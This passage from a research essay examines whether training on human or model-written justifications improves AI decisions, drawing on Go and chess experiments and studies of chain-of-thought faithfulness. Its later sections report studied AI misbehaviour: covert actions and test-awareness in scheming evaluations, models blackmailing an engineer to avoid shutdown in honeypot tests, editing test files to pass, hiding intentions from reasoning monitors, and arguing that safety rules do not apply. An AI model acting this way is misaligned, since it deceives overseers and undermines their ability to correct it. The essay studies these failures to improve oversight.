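After reinforcement learning, the model that learned from bare moves often wrote reasoning that had little to do with the move it played. Training on best lines largely avoided this. With 60 million tokens, it also brought the average rank to 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the mix based on bare moves.

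Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested reasons that contain no words. Their chess models write only moves, and each reasoning trace lists several possible continuations, sampled from a model trained on human games, before the solution. Fine-tuning on the solution alone improved single-attempt accuracy on chess puzzles at every model size. Adding the traces raised pass@16 for the larger models, especially on hard puzzles. A list of continuations can therefore help a model find more solutions, even without an explanation of what the moves are for.

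### Moving one stone

A model can use a Go term in roughly the right places without being able to tell when it applies. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, October 2026) tested this with atari and a related idea, *sente*. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it nearby or suffer a large loss. An atari is often sente, but the opponent can ignore it if the threatened stones are worth less than a move elsewhere.

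They first fine-tuned the smaller LoGos on 9,398 moves from the games Tomlin and colleagues had collected. Each target contained a program-chosen Go term, KataGo's win rate for the move, and the reviewer's comment, in that order. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions, X and Y, that differ only in the location of one stone. Move A is an atari in X but not in Y. In another 500 positions, Z, move A is an atari the opponent can safely ignore. The table shows KataGo's average win rates for A and for an alternative, B.

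| Position | Win rate after A | Win rate after B |
|---|---|---|
| X: A is an atari and sente | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Y: A is no longer an atari | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Z: A is an atari but not sente | 3.8% | 47.9% |

The model labelled A correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs, whereas tossing a coin for each label would have got 25% right. The model did worse because it usually called A an atari in both positions (58.1% of the pairs) or in neither (25.8%). It was much better at recognising that B was not an atari, getting both positions right for 91.8% of the pairs.

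Chen and colleagues suggest that the model detects groups with few liberties but can't reliably determine whether a move leaves exactly one. Its accuracy on real ataris fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more. So "this is atari" was not learnable for this model from its 1,684 examples of atari, even though its input included the whole board and a short program can check for atari exactly.

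The model's labels were also linked to which move it rated higher. The researchers compared its predicted win rates for A and B only when one was above 50% and the other below, which happened in about 9% of the Y and Z positions. In Y, A is a bad move. The model rated A above B in 90.8% of these comparisons (about 59 of 65) when it wrongly labelled A an atari, and in 11 of 22 when it correctly gave A another label.

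In Z, A is a bad move, but calling it an atari is correct. The model preferred A in 73.1% of the comparisons when it used that label and in 26.3% when it didn't. "Atari" went with a preference for the move whether the label was true, as in Z, or false, as in Y. Correcting the label might therefore help in Y, but in Z the model would need a further reason, such as "White can give up those two stones."

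The researchers note that they found an association but did not test whether the label causes the preference. A group with few liberties could make the model both write "atari" and predict a high win rate. They also tested only one fine-tuned model and didn't compare it with one trained without the terms, so they can't tell whether learning the terms helped or hurt. The comparisons are also less informative because 45% of the win rates in the training data were below 1% or above 99%. The model answered in at most 128 tokens, too few for the long analyses that LoGos originally learned to write.

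### QUEEN builds new explanations from its own

The chess model QUEEN, also from October 2026, learns from explanations written by a language model, not by people. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to Leela, a chess network that plays extremely well but can't explain its moves. They first trained the language model to read Leela's internal activations by having it answer factual questions, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained it on about 8,600 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, after using the chess engine Stockfish to remove those that recommended bad moves.

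At this point, the model had an Elo rating of 1782. On this scale, a player who is 400 points stronger can expect to score about 91%. The next stage was based on a standard principle in chess programming, which defines the value of a position $s$ for the player to move as

$$V(s) = \max_a \big[-V(s_a)\big]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A program can use this to improve its estimate for one position by looking at its estimates for the positions that follow. Bhaskar and colleagues did the same with text:

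1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three to be mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst one.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If any of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position, where the model evidently has something to learn.
4. Otherwise, another language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position, with instructions not to add anything new.
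5. The researchers discard the new explanation if Stockfish prefers the line of play in the old one. They train the model on the rest and repeat the process.

The rating rose to 2697 after seven rounds, despite a dip in the fifth. The median grandmaster on the online chess server Lichess has a rating of 2730, and the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2201. Each rating comes from only 32 games, but a rise of 915 points is far too large to be noise.

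Like LeAct in poker, this method improves a model's decisions by selecting among reasons the model can already write. Stockfish guided the selection throughout, and Leela supplied much of the chess knowledge. The reported ablations remove Leela or the factual questions but not the explanations, so they don't show how strong the model would have become if trained on Stockfish's best moves alone in the same positions.

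In another version, the first explanations came from a program that filled in templates using Stockfish's older, hand-written rules for judging positions, rather than from a language model that had read human chess writing. This version was rated 2115 after the first explanations and 2497 three rounds later, compared with 1782 and 2346 for the original. The rules still contain human ideas about chess, but nobody had to explain individual moves.

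QUEEN was weaker at describing chess ideas. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the models' explanations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they used concepts such as forks and pins. QUEEN scored 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and GPT-5.6-Sol 3.61. A model may grade its own writing too highly, but that wouldn't explain Gemini's lead over QUEEN. The researchers say that their method can't teach the model to describe patterns it hasn't seen described, and that a false description can pass from one round to the next. Stockfish checks the moves in an explanation but not the prose. LoGos has a similar problem because its reward didn't depend on whether the explanation was right.

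### The missing test of human reasons

Engine analysis can make a large difference to how well a language model plays, but none of these experiments shows whether human reasons do. The closest chess study is *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Experts, some of world-champion level, devised rules for deciding which strategic idea applied to a move, and each kind of idea had about 20 possible wordings. Stockfish supplied short lines of play.

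An 8-billion-parameter model had to choose the better of two chess moves. It was right 63.5% of the time without explanations, 89.7% with strategic explanations and 95.2% with both kinds. However, these explanations were in the input, and some revealed the answer, such as a line that ended in "Checkmate!"

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to write the strategic explanations. When GPT-4o read them, it chose the better move 51.0% of the time, about chance. But it scored only 52.8% with the original explanations, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of the new ones. They did not report how well their own model chose after reading explanations it had written, the result that matters for Christiano's proposal.

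The missing experiment would train the same model several times on the same human games, changing only the text that accompanies each move:

- no text
- the human comment as written
- the human comment after an adjustment, such as filling in the missing steps
- engine analysis of about the same length
- a human comment from a different position

If the original comments worked no better than comments from other positions, their content would not be helping. Comparing the adjusted comments with the original ones would test Christiano's remark about learnability, and comparing them with the engine analysis would show whether people add anything that an engine doesn't. To test the claim about speed, researchers could vary the number of games and see how many each version needs to reach the same accuracy. They would have to do this with equal numbers of positions and again with equal numbers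 of tokens, since the choice between the two may explain why the Go and chess results disagree. Pairs of positions that differ by one stone could test whether the model's statements about dead groups and ladders are correct.

The Go Teaching Ladder could supply the comments, but most of them would need sorting first. Its reviewers commented on other people's moves and often criticised them. One comment begins "Bad shape" and recommends a different move. A model that imitated both the original move and this comment would learn to play bad moves and explain why they are bad. Researchers could keep only the moves that reviewers approved of, use the moves that reviewers suggested instead, or ask strong players to comment on their own games, as Christiano proposed.

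Computing power shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If accuracy is around 50%, 10,000 test positions would usually be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LoGos on their 9,398 examples in about four hours on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, one training run on all 458,182 comments would take about eight days.

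## Whether the adjusted justification still explains the decision

Christiano's hope that people could correct an AI through its justifications depends on those justifications being connected to its decisions. LoGos often explained good moves badly. A strong player could notice that, but would find it harder to tell when a correct explanation had played no part in choosing the move.

### What the training loss leaves open

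The loss for a justification $z$ followed by a decision $y$ equals $-\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)$, so it is low whenever the model gives the person's text and move a high joint probability, regardless of how it computes them. Suppose two programs are equally likely to write "the corner group is dead" and then play elsewhere. Program A uses the sentence to rule out a move in the corner. Program B recognises the right move from the pattern of stones and would play it whatever it had written. Their losses are equal, so training does not favour A. An evaluator that reads only the justification and the move couldn't tell them apart either.

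The difference between A and B shows if someone changes the sentence to "the corner group is alive". A now plays in the corner, and B doesn't. A person would hardly ever write that sentence about this position, so the training examples barely constrain what a program does with it.

A program is more likely to depend on the text it writes when it can't reach the decision any other way, as when it writes running totals to compute parity. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the causal role of written reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task. A program might therefore keep writing the same justifications after it becomes strong enough to choose its moves without them.

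### Changing the reasoning

The most direct test of faithfulness is to alter or remove part of the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that its influence on the answer varied widely between tasks.

Such tests can mislead in both directions. A model may correct an inserted mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text had no influence. An edit may also change the answer merely by disrupting the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses this second problem by making only edits that have a known consequence. If a solution multiplies 3 boxes by 4 pens per box and the edit turns 3 into 5, the answer should go from 12 to 20. An answer of 13 would show that the edit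 disrupted the model, but not that the model was using that step.

Text can also influence a decision without appearing in the model's later explanation of it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting a fragment in a model's reasoning trace with an instruction to leave out an obvious item. In one case, the instruction was to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The fragments changed the answers but did not appear in the explanations the models gave when asked. A person could have corrected these answers by editing the trace, but would not have found the cause by reading only the later explanation.

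Other researchers look for the decision inside the network before the model has written anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint planted in the question. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole trace.

Each of these tests covers a single answer. Christiano wanted to correct the program itself, which would mean training it on the corrected sentence and then checking its play in other positions. An edit that changes one move is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the correction will carry over to those positions.

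### Planting a cue

Researchers can also add a cue to a question, such as a remark that favours option B, and select the cases where the cue changes the model's answer. If the model's reasoning in those cases doesn't mention the cue, it has left out a cause of the answer.

Young ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs that included a cue. In those 10,276 runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who devised the six cues in 2025, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

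Models acknowledged suggestions from a user or an expert more often (53.9% of the time) than cues that appealed to consistency (35.5%). Young also summarises work by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages depend on how the cases are classified and which text is read. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from a user or an expert, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so the answers often omitted an acknowledgment that was in the trace.

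A model passes this test if it mentions the cue, even if the rest of its reasoning is invented. Cues are also artificial, and a developer could train a model to mention them without making its other reasons more accurate.

### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by what a reader can do with them. One model decides a case, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

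$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most from real records in medicine and business. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that made the same decision, even if that model was stronger. This is evidence that the explanations contain some self-knowledge and are not just plausible stories about the case.

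However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men.

The test measures how well a justification predicts a model's decisions, but not whether it causes them. A model could describe its own habits accurately even if the description didn't produce any particular decision. Prediction may be enough for someone who wants to anticipate the model's mistakes, but correcting the model through its justification requires that the justification cause the decision.

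### What each adjustment keeps

Adjusting a justification can preserve some of its qualities and damage others. In the table, "measured" means that at least one experiment gives evidence about the entry, and "inferred" means that the judgement is based only on how the method works.

| Adjustment | Correct reasons | Readable text | The human's own grounds | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
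| The human adapts | Probably kept (inferred) | Probably kept (inferred) | Partly replaced (inferred) | Uncertain (inferred) |
| The AI expands a solution | Faulty steps can enter (measured) | Fuller but longer (measured) | Main ideas kept, new steps added (inferred) | Stronger than after training on answers alone (measured) |
| A search selects reasons | Bad reasons can pass (measured) | Sometimes better than human text (measured) | Lost if only the decision is known (inferred) | Not favoured by checking the answer (measured) |
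| The reasons follow a fixed form | Easier to check (inferred) | Usually kept (inferred) | Lost where they don't fit the form (inferred) | Strong or weak, depending on the design (measured) |

When people adapt their justifications so that an AI can learn them, they still endorse every sentence, but they may replace the grounds that produced their judgement with grounds the AI can copy. People already substitute grounds unintentionally when they explain their decisions afterwards. A program that perfectly imitated such a person would also decide first and find reasons later.

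Expansion keeps the outline of the human's argument but may add rationalisation shortcuts. It may also connect the justification more strongly to the decision, because it supplies steps the learner needs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives some support for this. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on explicit reasoning traces, rather than on answers alone, made its reasoning more faithful before reinforcement learning began. The study did not compare terse human solutions with expanded ones.

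Selecting reasons because they end in the right answer does little for faithfulness, since models have no general preference for faithful reasoning (*Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, 2026). The paper proposes mapping which earlier steps each step should depend on, and penalising a model when its next step depends on anything else.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that rewarding models that read images only for correct answers often made their reasoning less faithful as training went on. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning also supported them helped keep the two consistent, but training could then collapse onto shortcuts.

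LeAct's usefulness gain is a better filter in this respect because it amounts to a small causal test. But it tests the learner before the next round of training, and the trained model may come to make the same decision without the reason.

Fixed forms give both the strongest and the weakest connections between justification and decision. The connection is strongest when a program carries out the reasons, as in Babble Labble, but Young notes that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program. Thought Cloning and the driving models both pass the reasons to the part of the model that acts, but only Thought Cloning produced a strong connection, so passing the reasons on isn't enough.

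A developer can also train a model so that its answer depends more on its written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports experiments on mathematics problems that came with a hint, which was sometimes wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, models often used the hint without mentioning it. The researchers tried several changes to the training meant to make information reach the answer through the written reasoning, and all of them made models mention the hint much more often. To check that more than the wording had changed, the researchers altered the hint in either the problem or the reasoning, and found that the answer had become more sensitive to the reasoning. One of the changes also made models better at resisting wrong hints.

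### Rules from people, reasons from models

Developers also use learned reasons to train a model's conduct. The decision may be whether to help with a request, or whether to break a rule to reach a goal. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version for its o-series models:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, which people wrote. It reasons about the rules and then answers.
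2. The developers remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer.
3. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a model that has access to the rules.

The model that reads the rules is in the same position as the informed copy in DAIL. People supplied the rules but none of the reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o.

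OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a follow-up with the evaluation company Apollo Research, used the method to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. The developers wanted models to avoid covert actions for the right reasons, not just hide them better, so they taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short list of principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell by only a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

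The models had also become more likely to notice that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, and decreased when they added them. So the reasoning influenced the behaviour, but some of that influence came from reasoning about the test rather than about the principles.

Copying another model's safety reasoning works less well. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models on reasoning traces from seven stronger ones. The students learned the form of the reasoning more thoroughly than the behavior that went with it, and sometimes gave a harmful answer after reasoning about safety. Internally, these harmful answers were closer to what the student would have produced before training. Choosing the one of eight answers least similar to that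 earlier output cut the success of attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests.

Training on borrowed reasoning can also damage a model's other abilities. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points on reasoning tests after training on safety traces from a different model of similar size. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the learner rewrite the safety traces before training on them, and keeps the original where the rewrite fails a check. Yang, Pang and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for mathematics.

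*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) gives people a larger role by using principles they supplied. It picks principles at random from a large pool for each training example, then tests the model on principles it has never seen. The model again generates the reasoning itself.

### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The strongest evidence that reasons improve conduct comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper used *honeypots*, fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

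Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples of Claude declining opportunities to misbehave, similar to those in the test, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The new examples still showed good behaviour, but the responses now discussed the model's values. Training on the best version of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

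The experiment supports the claim that *ethical* reasons taught the model more than correct behaviour with other kinds of analysis. It doesn't quite compare reasons with no reasons, because in a printed example without the instruction, the model also analysed its situation at length, but mostly in terms of its practical goals. The added instruction could have changed the tone and the plans as well as the reasons.

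In another dataset, which contained no honeypots, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical problem. Three million tokens of this worked about as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot examples, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's guiding document in view. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so adjusting the reasons accounted for most of the reduction here.

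Claude wrote all these reasons as explanations for users, not as hidden traces. Humans contributed only the guiding document. *Claude's constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains its rules because Anthropic wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with the reasoning, so that Claude can act well where no rule applies.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of trials, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation. Reasons are only part of the explanation for that record. Kutasov and colleagues note that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on honeypots much like the test, and that later models had more varied training of several kinds. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

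Kim and Kim (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Refuse without Refusal*. They took 256 refusals of harmful requests and used another model to edit them, varying only the parts of each response. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with two sets of harmful requests and with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

| Training target | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest |
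|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal alone | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% |
| Reasons alone | 2% | 6% | 71% |

The model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the reasons came before the refusal, but not when they came after it. Wadhwa and colleagues found the reverse for everyday questions, where reasons worked better after the answer. Dropping the stock refusal phrase helped more, though it made the model slightly less safe on one set. A stock refusal is the same whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce it from a single alarming word. Reasons that named the requested action raised compliance with the harmless requests to 80%, compared with 66% for vague reasons.

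In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether it matters which reason a model learns. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on three versions of the same five rules, using text that language models wrote. One version gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from one of the five, loyalty to America. When asked to explain a choice, the models trained with reasons gave the kind of reason they had learned, but their conduct hardly differed.

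The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same rewards. By 120 steps the gap had almost closed, whichever reasons the model had learned. The trained models used the rules they had learned to make excuses. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

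This counts against the idea that any reason will make a rule more robust. But there was only one training run per version, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason to be honest. The three versions also required the same behaviour, so a model could act on its reason and most tests would not detect it. Khursheed and colleagues contrast their result with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules.

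*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models either on a description of a cautious character or on worked examples of cautious choices. In unfamiliar formats, two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases after training on the description, compared with 46% to 57% after training on examples. For two Gemma models, the examples worked as well or better. Conduct can also generalise without written reasons as targets. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in 5% of the training data and improved results on 7 of 10 alignment evaluations. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations didn't have this effect.

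### An aid to oversight, or misplaced trust

Researchers who want to use written reasons for oversight point out that incomplete reasons can still be useful. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that reading a coding agent's reasoning caught cheating far better than watching its actions alone. The excuses that Khursheed and colleagues found were stated openly, so a monitor could look for a model arguing that its rules don't apply. Hu and Clune found a fault in their agent by reading its thoughts. Mayne and colleagues add that tests with planted cues target failures that may disappear as models improve, and don't measure the information that explanations do contain.

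Critics answer that fluency leads people to trust reasons more than they should. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most participants agreed, the majority's answer was still right only 42% of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale to please the user, and that its explanations can change from one run to the next. Training on human reasons would probably increase this misplaced trust, since it makes the text more like what readers expect.

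The defenders can reply that Levy and colleagues set an unusually hard task. Someone who reads "I'll change the test file so that it passes" doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to it. People can also check a reason against the program's other decisions, as the predictors did in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

A more serious objection is that text stops being good evidence once developers train it to look right. Baker and colleagues found that a model learned to hide its intentions when it was rewarded for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. OpenAI warns that reading a model's reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning. Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview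 to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident.

Christiano's method deliberately applies this kind of pressure by raising the probability of reasons a person would give. A program that was going to write "I'll change the test file" may learn to write what a conscientious programmer would, even if it still changes the file. Fine-tuning on good reasons may hide less than rewarding clean-looking ones, but these studies don't compare the two.

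One response is to train the behaviour and the stated reasons to agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) does this by changing the behaviour, the explanations or both. Changing the behaviour to fit the stated rule raised the accuracy of predictions made without seeing the rule from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rule to improve them. The paper attributes this to vague rules, which push the model towards generally good behaviour rather than anything specific to the rule.

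Another option is to leave the reasoning trace alone and train only an explanation that comes after it. The trace then remains usable as evidence, and people still get a readable explanation. But that explanation can no longer influence the decision. Also, in Young's keyword search, models left most acknowledgments of the cue out of the text they wrote for users.
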